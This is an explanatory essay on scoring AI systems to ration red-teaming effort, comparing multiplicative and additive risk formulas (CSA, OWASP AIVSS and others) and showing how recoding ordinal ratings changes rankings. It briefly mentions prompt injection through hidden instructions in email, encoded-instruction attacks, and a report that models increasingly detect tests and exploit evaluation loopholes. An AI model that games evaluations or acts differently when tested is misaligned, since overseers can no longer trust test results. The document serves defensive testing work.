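# Do multiplicative ordinal risk scores allocate AI red-teaming effort well?

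## What is a product score, and what decision is it meant to guide?

A product score is a number that organisations use to compare the risks of their AI systems. Staff rate each system on a few short scales, often from 1 to 5, for factors such as how much harm it could do and how many people can reach it. They then multiply the ratings, and the systems with the largest products are tested first. The method needs no data beyond the staff's judgement, and it produces one list that a manager can act on.

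The systems are waiting for AI red teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system for flaws and harmful behaviour that an adversary or a careless user might bring out. The practice comes from computer security, where a red team simulates an attack so that defenders can learn how to protect a system under realistic conditions (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*). A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

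The careless user belongs in the definition because AI systems can do harm with no attacker present. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's testers sometimes play a scammer and sometimes a bereaved or distressed person who turns to a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to give harmful content to someone who stumbled on it than to someone who worked to get it.

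### Why organisations ration testing

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI Red Team, set up in 2018, carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. By SC Media's summary, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (assistants built into other software). The pace has since risen, with DIGIT reporting 67 operations for 2024 and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* giving more than 100 for 2025.

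But Microsoft also counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The two figures cover different periods, and one operation can cover several products, so their ratio would not mean much. Still, the red team can have given only a small share of those releases an operation of their own. Product teams do their own assessments, and the central team concentrates on new and high-impact technology. Microsoft also has unusually large resources, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming by outside experts takes so much time and money that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale.

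Part of the expense is expertise. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team had to call in specialists. That was in January 2025, a long time ago in this field, yet the advice at the end of 2026 is much the same. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend testing a model as a coding agent and then having cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. (They write for Scale AI, a company in the testing business.)

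Results also go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers often change a system after release, so an old finding may no longer apply and a new risk may have gone unexamined. A system that a team tested in March may have a new model and new tools by June, and the team then has to consider it for testing again. A test that finds no problems is also weaker evidence than it used to be. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

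By January 2025, Microsoft's team had found fully manual testing impractical and had built PyRIT, an open-source framework that generates attack prompts, runs them and scores the replies. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, report that their company's AI agent, which assembles tests from a plain-language request, cuts weeks of preparation to hours. With this much automation, testing everything in a first pass seems sensible. But people still have to work out which of the many findings are real and distinct, and then get them fixed. Their time is now scarcer than tests, so they still need a queue.

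The number of successful attacks can be a poor measure of how many different kinds of attack a tool has found. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked one small model with two automated tools, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successes. One tool collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The model retrained on the larger collection did worse against attacks it had not seen before. At its worst, 19 of 40 attempts against it succeeded, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to such tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks.

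Experience with ordinary software suggests that the next backlog may be in handling flaws after they are found. In Project Glasswing, selected organisations use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in software. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the bottleneck was now people's capacity to triage, report and patch what the model found. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that 9.8% of the findings had reached the people who maintain the software, and that 0.8% had a fix. These percentages do not carry over to flaws in AI systems, but those flaws are probably no quicker to clear, because many, as Sinha and colleagues stress, have no known fix. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, expects people to keep rationing their effort however capable the tools become, partly because no program or specification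 captures exactly what its owners want.

So by late 2026, red teams have to ration skilled human time. Testers spend it planning attacks on a particular system, judging what the automated tools find, and following repairs through to completion. A tester-day is one day of this work by one person.

### Ratings and what they measure

Any rationing scheme needs some measure of which systems matter more. A product score builds this measure from ordinal ratings, which rank things by some quality without showing how much more of it one has than another. For example, Ahmad and colleagues mention that red teamers mark the risk of each finding as low, medium or high. A high finding is worse than a medium one, but nobody has established whether it is twice or a hundred times as bad. Replacing the words with 1, 2 and 3 doesn't establish this either, because any other increasing numbers would work equally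 well as labels.

A ratio scale holds more information than an ordinal scale. It has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful on it. Money and events per year are both on ratio scales, so it makes sense to multiply them. Twenty failures a year at £1,000 each cost £20,000 a year. Multiplying an impact rating of 4 by an exposure rating of 5 also gives 20, but that 20 has no clear unit.

With four factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5, the formula is

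**product score = impact × exposure × autonomy × change rate**

and the result lies between 1 and 625. Published formulas vary in their factors and their arithmetic, but these four stand for concerns that testers themselves raise.

*Impact* is the harm that would follow if the system failed or someone abused it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with impact, and they give the example that the same language model is much riskier when it summarises patient records than when it assists with creative writing.

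*Exposure* is how easily trouble can reach the system. It depends on how many people use the system and how much material from strangers it reads. An assistant that summarises employees' email may be open only to employees, but it reads text from anyone who knows an employee's address, and a scammer can hide instructions in that text. Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams quantify the value of the AI system's assets and the likelihood that someone will exploit them, two measures close to impact and exposure, before an exercise begins.

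*Autonomy* is how much the system can do without a person approving each step. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that agents, with their higher privileges and access to outside tools, give attackers more ways in and also make a successful attack more damaging. (Autonomy therefore overlaps with both exposure and impact, which is a little awkward for a formula that multiplies all three.)

*Change rate* is how often the model, its instructions, its tools or its data change. The score includes it because the faster a system changes, the sooner its last test results become outdated.

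### Three systems and their scores

Suppose a company has three AI systems, and its staff have rated them like this:

| System | Impact | Exposure | Autonomy | Change rate | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a public chatbot | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| B, a payments agent | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| C, an internal document assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 81 |

Anyone on the internet can talk to the chatbot, and its developers adjust it constantly, but the worst harm it can do is fairly mild. Few people can reach the payments agent and it rarely changes, but it moves money largely on its own. The document assistant ranks first by one point, although it is middling in every respect.

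A and B tie because they have the same four ratings, 5, 4, 2 and 2, in different places, and multiplication ignores which factor each rating belongs to. Many people would worry first about the payments agent, the only one of the three with a top rating for impact. They might be wrong, because the table doesn't show how often failures would actually happen or how much harm they would do.

### Ordering, tiering and dividing a budget

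How much C's one-point lead matters depends on what the company does with the scores. The simplest use is to rank the systems. The company tests C first and tosses a coin to choose between A and B. The size of the gap doesn't affect the ranking, since 81 against 80 gives the same order as 81 against 8. Ranking only requires that higher scores go with a greater need for testing.

A company with hundreds of systems may prefer to sort them into tiers, each with its own set of duties. Suppose every system scoring above 80 gets a full exercise by human testers and the rest get an automated scan. Then C gets human testers, while A and B get the scan. If the threshold were one point lower, all three would get human testers. For tiers to work, the ranking must be correct and each score must have a fixed meaning, so that 81 marks the same level of concern this year as last year, and for a chatbot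 as for a payments agent. The threshold is also hard to choose, because C is at the midpoint of every scale but scores only 13% of the maximum.

An organization can assign systems to tiers without calculating a product score. Microsoft has its staff answer a small set of factual questions about each generative AI release, and the answers determine which requirements apply. A system gets an additional review for sensitive uses if it meets any one of three criteria, such as a risk of serious physical or psychological injury.

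Dividing a budget requires the most from the scores. Suppose the company has 30 tester-days for the quarter. If it divides them in proportion to the scores, A and B get 9.96 days each and C gets 10.08, about an hour more. If it instead works down the list from the highest score, and a thorough exercise takes 20 days, C gets 20 and A and B share the remaining 10. Both plans follow the ranking but divide the time very differently.

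Proportional sharing also assumes that the scores lie on a ratio scale, so that C carries 81/80 of the risk that A does. Even if that were true, the company would not know how much a day of testing achieves on each system. Ten days on a chatbot that earlier teams have tested thoroughly might find nothing new, while two days on an untested payments agent might expose a costly fault. Some testing achieves almost nothing, however much harm the system could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues note, for example, that small models often cannot read text in encodings such as base64, so attacking them with encoded instructions would probably waste resources.

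The company therefore has two questions to answer about its scores. The first is whether C's rank above A and B, based on its score of 81, depends on how the levels were numbered. The second is whether a correct ranking would be enough to decide how to spend the 30 days, since a company could rank its systems perfectly and still divide its testers' time badly.

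## Which scoring formulas are used for AI systems?

Engineers were multiplying short ratings long before anyone applied the method to AI. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how likely the failure is to slip past the existing checks, with 10 for one that they would almost certainly miss. The three ratings multiply to give the risk priority number:

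**risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection**

Multiplying the three ratings gives a score between 1 and 1,000. A weak weld rated 8, 3 and 5 scores 120, so the team deals with it before a loose trim panel rated 3, 6 and 4, which scores 72. Critics have found many faults in the method, but people still use it and have applied the same form of scoring to AI.

Engineers rate one failure at a time, so the severity and occurrence scores describe the same event. But someone who scores a whole AI system may be combining the harm from its worst failure with the likelihood of its most common one.

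### The Cloud Security Alliance's product

The closest published relative of the four-factor product score is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025). The alliance is a not-for-profit industry body that issues security guidance, and it released this white paper in November 2025 for firms that build AI systems or buy them from vendors. The formula is

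**system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact**

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. Autonomy is the same factor as in the company's formula, and permission is what the system can read, change or run. Impact, which the white paper also calls impact radius, is the most harm that one bad event could plausibly do, given the system's autonomy and permissions. Autonomy and permission therefore count twice, once on their own and once as part of impact. None of the four factors is a likelihood. The alliance wants assessors to start from the worst case and argues that threats change while the possible consequences stay much the same.

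The white paper's text describes five-point ratings, but its scoring table has only three levels, low (1), medium (2) and high (3). In the first of its two worked examples, a tool that suggests marketing content is rated 1 on everything and scores 1. In the second, an agent that can change access policies on live systems is rated 3, 2, 3 and 3, and the printed score is 48.

Those four ratings multiply to 54, not 48. No four ratings from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48, which would take five ratings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3). Four ratings on a five-point scale can, for instance 4 × 3 × 2 × 2, so the number may be left over from an earlier draft. It already appeared in the Cloud Security Alliance's October preview, *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025). The error matters to anyone adopting the formula, because 54 is two-thirds of the maximum on a three-point scale, while 48 is less than 8% of the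 maximum on a five-point scale.

The white paper also sorts systems into low, medium and high risk, but it sets no numerical cut-offs. With three levels per factor, only 15 different scores are possible, and the gaps between them widen towards the top, where the five highest are 24, 27, 36, 54 and 81. A system rated medium on every factor scores 16, about a fifth of the maximum, and without cut-offs it is unclear whether that score counts as medium risk. The alliance defines its tiers in words. In one of its examples, a financial firm's customer-service chatbot is medium risk because its mistakes would annoy customers or cause minor compliance trouble, and a trading agent is high risk because it could lose millions in seconds. Neither rating is calculated from the formula. A firm can therefore assign a tier using either the score or the descriptions, and the two methods may give different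 results.

The scoring is meant to help apply "proportionate controls and oversight", according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025). A system's tier determines how many of the more than 240 AI controls in the alliance's catalogue it needs, and these controls include testing. Medium-risk systems get adversarial testing, but they may need outside red-team exercises less often than high-risk systems, for which the alliance considers continuing red teaming necessary. The score can therefore influence how often a system is red-teamed, but only through its tier. It doesn't set the order in which systems within a tier are tested or the number of tester-days for each. The white paper's examples are hypothetical, and it describes no organisation that has scheduled its tests this way.

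The alliance advises keeping the four ratings alongside the total, because two vendors with the same score can have very different "risk shapes". The chatbot and the payments agent, which both score 80, are an example.

It also describes multiplication as an advantage, since a small improvement in one factor lowers the whole score. Lowering autonomy from 3 to 2 cuts the score by a third, and lowering it from 2 to 1 cuts it by half. But those fractions come from how the levels are numbered. If the company makes its payments agent ask for approval before large transfers, expected losses might fall by a tenth or by nine-tenths, and the score would fall by the same amount either way.

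### OWASP's score for agent vulnerabilities

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, has published a more elaborate formula in its *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks*. The project released version 0.8, apparently the latest, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS scores one vulnerability in an AI agent, not the agent as a whole. The assessor begins with the flaw's base score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 severity rating for software flaws. The assessor then raises it according to what the agent can do. There are ten factors, among them autonomy, access to tools, memory that lasts between sessions, links with other agents and the ability to modify itself. Each factor gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it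 is fully present. The full formula is

**AIVSS = (CVSS base + (10 − CVSS base) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor**

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

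One of OWASP's ten worked cases concerns an attacker who gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. As a software flaw this is minor, with a CVSS base of 2.1, which leaves a gap of 7.9 below the maximum. The assistant gets 1 on six of the factors, 0.5 on autonomy and 0 on the other three, for a sum of 6.5. The calculation then goes:

- uplift: 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
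- before mitigation: 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08
- final score, with no mitigation: 7.1, in the High band

OWASP's advice in a case like this is to restrict the agent, because repairing the underlying flaw would barely change the score.

The score depends heavily on the two multipliers, which OWASP tells assessors to assume are 0.97 and 1 unless they have evidence for other values. The same flaw would score 4.7 (Medium) if it were only theoretical, or if the attack had been demonstrated but strong safeguards were in place. A theoretical flaw with strong safeguards would score 3.1 (Low). The lowest mitigation value, 0.67, is provisional, and OWASP plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

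AIVSS multiplies quite differently from a product score, as a little algebra shows. Write *u* for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the score is then

**10 − (10 − CVSS base) × (1 − u)**

The formula multiplies the amounts by which the CVSS base score and the factor sum fall short of their maximums. If either shortfall is small, the product is small and the score is high, so a severe flaw or a very capable agent is enough by itself to produce a high score. In contrast, a score that multiplies the ratings themselves is high only when every rating is high. A low factor sum can never pull a flaw's score below its CVSS base. Only the mitigation factor can do that, by a third at most.

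The drawback is that final scores cluster near the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten cases, the CVSS base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the final scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of them are in the Critical band. In the case of an agent that an attacker tricks into misusing its tools, the factors sum to 9 out of 10 but add only half a point because the base score was already 9.4.

OWASP warns against reading much into the decimals. Its scores "are not interval data", meaning that the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat scores in the same band as equal. Under that rule, seven of the ten worked cases tie for first place. Scores of 7.2 and 8.9 count as equal because both are High, while 6.8 and 7.2 differ because 6.8 is Medium. The warning covers only finished scores,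 although producing them already involves adding up ten ordinal ratings and multiplying the sum by a gap on another scale.

OWASP intends the scores mainly for deciding which flaws to fix first, and its project team is working with partners on a decision-tree method, SSVC, for the same purpose. OWASP also recommends that a committee use the scores, alongside its members' judgement, to class each system as high, moderate or low risk. The class then determines how deeply testers examine the system before release and whether it needs additional red teaming.

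That is close to the decision a red team faces, although the committee must decide how to turn scores into a class. One agent can have many vulnerability scores, and the committee isn't supposed to average them. The scores also rate flaws that are already known, which helps a company decide what to repair, but a red team is looking for flaws that nobody has found yet. Assessors could get around this by scoring OWASP's ten standard risks for every agent in advance, but they would then have to do ten assessments per agent instead of one.

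### The Degree of Autonomy score

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score whole agents and attach specific tests to the result. They write for financial institutions that already keep an inventory of their statistical models and now have to add agents to it. Their formula both multiplies and adds:

**score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score**

Impact is scored from 1 to 10. Autonomy is scored from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score is the sum of weights for the tools that the agent can use, capped at 20. The weight is 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data, 1 for one that reads external data, 2.5 for one that can make reversible changes, and 5 for one that can make irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer.

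The highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or above (75% of the maximum) go into Tier 1, those scoring from 15.2 (40%) up to 28.5 go into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3. A Tier 1 agent has to pass tests with malicious prompts and tests of extreme values for every tool setting, and its owners must collect at least 500 records of its reasoning. A Tier 3 agent needs only checks on the distribution of its outputs. It might therefore never undergo adversarial testing before release, which makes the cut-offs very important for a red team.

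The cap on tools is meant to stop a long list of harmless tools from outweighing everything else. Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate the problem with an inventory of 17 invented agents, four in Tier 1, six in Tier 2 and seven in Tier 3. One Tier 3 agent is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. If the formula just added the uncapped tool weights to impact × autonomy, the indexer would score 32. They say this would wrongly put it near the top tier, but by their own figures it would rank eighth of the 17, still ahead of an agent that raises alerts when a trading limit is breached. With the weights and the cap, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

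In this example, the indexer is in Tier 3 mainly because of the weights. Without the cap, it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2, which is still Tier 3. It would need 70 read-only tools to reach Tier 2.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also say they prove that "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier", but their proof covers only agents whose impact and autonomy contribute almost nothing. Tools can add at most 8 points, which isn't enough to move such an agent out of Tier 3. They can still lift an agent that is just below a cut-off. For example, an agent with an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 3 scores 14.4 without any tools, and five read-only internal tools add one point and move it into Tier 2. In the 17-agent inventory, seven agents are a tier higher than their impact and autonomy alone would place them, and two of those are in Tier 1. The higher tier may be right for agents with dangerous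 tools.

Multiplying impact by autonomy, by contrast, keeps scores low for high-impact agents with little autonomy. An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 1 can never score more than 5.4 + 8 = 13.4, whatever tools it has, so it always lands in Tier 3. That tier is reasonable if the person who approves each action checks carefully. If that person gets tired and approves everything, the agent is far more dangerous than its tier indicates.

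The score also has no factor for exposure. Suppose the company gives its public chatbot an impact of 4, an autonomy of 5 (nobody checks individual replies) and three tools that read external data. The chatbot scores 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 3 = 13.2 and gets no adversarial tests, although anyone on the internet can attack it. The payments agent, with an impact of 9, an autonomy of 4 and a tool score of 11, gets 26.0 and misses Tier 1. These ratings are invented, and a different assessor might well give the payments agent an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 5, which would place it in Tier 1 automatically.

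Narayanan and Nagaraj support their framework with a simulation. In it, a failure in one Tier 1 agent blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and a separate monitor detected agents whose reasoning had drifted from its tested pattern. Both results concern what happens after scoring. The simulation did not test whether agents with higher scores cause more harm or have more flaws.

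### Weighted sums and a factor for change

Other frameworks drop multiplication. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, a paper that first appeared in August and that they revised in November, propose a weighted sum of four ratings from 1 to 3:

**risk score = w₁ × autonomy + w₂ × reversibility + w₃ × blast radius + w₄ × policy mutability**

Blast radius is how far the damage from a failure could spread. A high reversibility rating must mean that the system's actions are hard to undo, since it raises the score. Each institution chooses its own weights, which add up to 1, so the score also lies between 1 and 3. A system that scores 2.5 or above must have a set of engineering controls, including a kill switch and continuous monitoring for changes in its behaviour. Aldridge and Krawciw call this threshold provisional.

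Policy mutability measures how readily the system's decision rule changes and is the nearest published equivalent of a change-rate factor. It is included because banks and funds have traditionally validated a model once and then assumed that it would behave the same way until the next review. That assumption fails for a system that keeps learning or retraining.

They rate four kinds of system but do not total the ratings. With equal weights, a conventional rules engine for trading scores 1.5 to 1.75 (some of their ratings are ranges), a strategy that trades on news 1.75 to 2.25, a content pipeline made of several modules 2.0 to 2.5, and a trading agent that updates itself while running 2.5 to 2.75. Only the trading agent is sure to cross the threshold with these weights. If an institution instead gives blast radius a weight of 0.4 and the other factors 0.2 each, an agent at the lower end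 of its range scores 2.4 and the controls are no longer mandatory.

Multiplying ratings can nearly cancel a high one, and adding them still dilutes it. With equal weights, a system rated 3 for blast radius and 1 for everything else scores 1.5, well short of the 2.5 threshold. The four ratings must total at least 10 to reach that threshold, so no single rating can be enough.

Two other frameworks add or average their ratings but also account for a single high rating that the combined score could hide. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores individual actions by an agent, such as sending an email, using a weighted sum rescaled to 0–100. In its sample settings, an action goes ahead automatically if it scores below 30 and goes to a person if it scores above 60. *AURA* also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, so that a low total with one very high component prompts a closer look.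 *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) averages twelve ratings but also uses the highest one to help set the final tier.

It is hard to know how many organisations use formulas like these. In an informal LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of the finance professionals who responded said they had no working governance framework for AI agents. The respondents selected themselves, so the figure is weak evidence. Aldridge and Krawciw also found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings reported a formal governance policy for it. Many firms might not score risks at all if they didn't use a crude score.

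### What US bank regulators ask for

Banks have long had official guidance on how much effort to spend checking their models, which might be a natural place to look for a scoring rule. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011.

SR 26-2 ties effort to risk. Testing should be "commensurate with model complexity and materiality", where materiality depends on how much the bank's decisions rely on the model and on the model's purpose. A bank may find a model highly material on either ground, and such a model warrants closer oversight. This is closer to taking the higher of two ratings than to multiplying them. The guidance contains no scales, formula or cut-offs. It lists how often a model changes as a factor in the timing and frequency of validation, but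 does not list it as a component of the model's risk.

But a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it does cover, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, adds that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

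(The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. A bank that ranked its systems with a product score could probably leave the score itself unvalidated.)

### Multiplying and adding compared

The four main formulas for AI differ in what they multiply and in how far one low rating can pull down the result.

| Formula | Multiplied | Added | Can a low rating cancel a high one? | Reported validation |
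|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, CBRA | Criticality, autonomy, permission, impact | Nothing | Yes. Three ratings of 3 and one of 1 give 27 out of 81 | None; hypothetical examples |
| OWASP, AIVSS | The gap above the CVSS base, by the factor sum and threat multiplier; then the total, by the mitigation factor | Ten agent factors; the uplift and the CVSS base | Hardly. Strong mitigation removes a third at most | Ten worked scenarios; mitigation values await calibration |
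| Narayanan and Nagaraj, Degree of Autonomy | Impact and autonomy | The capped tool score | Yes. Minimal autonomy keeps an agent in the lowest tier | Simulation with 17 invented agents, which did not test the ranking |
| Aldridge and Krawciw, risk score | Nothing, apart from the weights | Autonomy, reversibility, blast radius, policy mutability | Partly. It dilutes the high one | Synthetic tests of a drift monitor, not of the score |

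None of the formulas or standards described here multiplies exactly impact, exposure, autonomy and change rate. A company that multiplies these four has probably combined familiar factors itself. Impact and autonomy appear in some form in all four formulas, but exposure and change rate have less support.

Of the four formulas, only AIVSS includes exposure, meaning what can reach the system. It does so through the CVSS base, which considers whether someone can attack over the internet and whether they need an account. The Cloud Security Alliance's permission factor sounds similar, but it measures what the system itself can reach.

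Only Aldridge and Krawciw's sum includes change rate. The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP both treat a major change as a reason to rescore the system, but they don't count the change itself toward the score.

Most of these documents give little justification for multiplying. The Cloud Security Alliance mentions one convenient result, the falling score, but doesn't argue that risk behaves like a product. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a better argument, with autonomy defined as the number of steps an agent takes between human checks. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, an agent that takes 20 steps between checks has a chance of just under 2%, almost 20 times that of a single step. Multiplication makes sense there because a count of steps is on a ratio scale, unlike an autonomy rating.

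The choice between multiplying and adding can also reverse a ranking. In the company's portfolio, the chatbot's ratings add up to 13, as do the payments agent's, and the document assistant's add up to 12. The document assistant comes first if the company multiplies its ratings and last if it adds them.

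## Does multiplying ordinal ratings mean anything?

The company can change its ranking of the three systems by numbering the levels of its scales differently, even if it still multiplies the ratings and nobody changes their mind about any of the systems. If the order of testing depends on the numbering, it is unclear what the company can learn about risk from the products.

### Four kinds of scale

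The usual way of thinking about this comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure a human sensation such as loudness, and its 19 members finished about as far apart as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that their disagreement was about the word "measurement". He counted any assignment of numbers to things by a rule as measurement, then asked how much information the numbers contain, which can be judged by how freely someone could replace them with other numbers without losing any of it.

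| Scale | What the numbers record | Permitted changes to the numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any that keep different things apart | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Which thing has more | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences as well | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
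| Ratio | Equal ratios as well | Multiply by a positive constant | Length |

The numbers on an ordinal scale can be recoded, meaning replaced with other numbers, as long as the order stays the same. The levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 can become 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, or 1, 7, 8, 90, 91.

The table leads to a test of meaningfulness. A statement about measurements is meaningful only if no permitted change to the numbers alters whether it is true. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres, so "twice as long" passes. "Twice as warm" fails because 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

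Averaging ordinal ratings is also a problem, because recoding them can change which group has the higher mean even when their order stays the same. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, compare one group with ratings of 1, 4 and 5 and another with ratings of 2, 3 and 6. The second group has the higher mean, 3.67 against 3.33. A recoding that keeps all six ratings in order turns the first group into 1, 5 and 6 and the second into 2, 2.1 and 6.1, which gives the first group the higher mean, 4 against 3.4. The first group has the higher median both before and after the recoding.

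The company's ratings are ordinal, so it may recode them with any numbers that keep the same order. Its four scales are also separate. A 4 for impact need not be equivalent to a 4 for exposure, so the company may recode one factor without changing the others.

### One set of ratings, four rankings

Here are the three systems again, with the same ratings throughout and four ways of numbering the levels.

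| Codes for the five levels | A, chatbot | B, payments agent | C, document assistant | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on every factor | 80 | 80 | 81 | C |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 on every factor | 512 | 512 | 256 | A and B |
| 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 on impact, 1 to 5 on the rest | 120 | 1,600 | 270 | B |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 on exposure, 1 to 5 on the rest | 400 | 160 | 243 | A |

In the second row, for example, the chatbot's ratings of 2, 5, 2 and 4 become 2, 16, 2 and 8, which multiply to 512. The document assistant is rated 3 on all four scales, and each 3 becomes 4, so its score is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. Each of the three systems comes first, alone or in a tie, under at least one set of codes. "The document assistant scores higher than the chatbot" is therefore not a meaningful statement about the ratings.

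These codes are not far-fetched. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several ways of numbering five levels, among them 1 to 5, 0 to 4, −2 to 2, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Another on the list runs from 5 down to 1. Suppose the company adopts it, so that 1 is the worst level and the lowest product goes to the front of the queue. The chatbot and the payments agent then score 32 and the document assistant 81. The document assistant moves from first place to last because somebody counted from the other end. (The codes from −2 to 2 are worse still. A system at the lowest level on all four factors gets (−2)⁴ = 16, and so does a system at the highest level on all four.)

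Critics of risk priority numbers have objected for years to multiplying severity, occurrence and detection ratings. Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020), in *dP-FMEA*, write that the product is "not a meaningful measure". Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls it "nonsense squared" and argues that multiplication requires a ratio scale.

### Hidden weights

A ranking needs slightly less than a ratio scale, because two kinds of recoding always preserve the order of the products. The first multiplies all the codes for a factor by a positive constant. If the company numbers its exposure levels 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, every system's score doubles. The second raises all the codes on all the factors to the same positive power. If the company squares every code, A and B get 6,400 and C gets 6,561, so C is still just ahead.

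Raising different factors to different powers is another matter. The last row of the table squares the exposure codes only, which amounts to putting exposure into the formula twice, and the chatbot takes the lead. Squaring only the impact codes gives A 160, B 400 and C 243. Logarithms show why this works like a weight. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so

**log score = p₁ log(impact) + p₂ log(exposure) + p₃ log(autonomy) + p₄ log(change rate)**

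where each *p* is the power for that factor. A formula with no visible weights has simply set all four to 1. Maisano and colleagues list this among the faults of the risk priority number, which treats its three factors as equally important without any argument that they are.

A wider range of codes can also give a factor more weight. Narayanan and Nagaraj's score rates impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, so impact can raise the product tenfold and autonomy only fivefold. They may intend this, but someone choosing the number of levels on a form is probably thinking about how finely people can judge, and may not notice that the choice affects the weights.

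The codes also determine how much each step counts. Multiplying codes of 1 to 5 gives the same ranking as adding their natural logarithms, which are 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.39 and 1.61. On the impact scale, going from negligible to minor harm (1 to 2) therefore adds 0.69, about three times the 0.22 added by going from severe to catastrophic harm (4 to 5). Using the formula means accepting this weighting, which I doubt many risk managers would do if asked directly.

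### When the ratings should be added

The codes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 put A and B level and C behind, just as adding the original ratings does. This happens with every set of systems. Each code is 2 raised to the power (rating − 1), and multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents:

**product of codes = 2^(sum of the four ratings − 4)**

A and B, whose ratings sum to 13, each score 2⁹ = 512, and C, whose ratings sum to 12, scores 2⁸ = 256. Multiplying codes that grow by a constant factor always ranks systems by the sum of their ratings.

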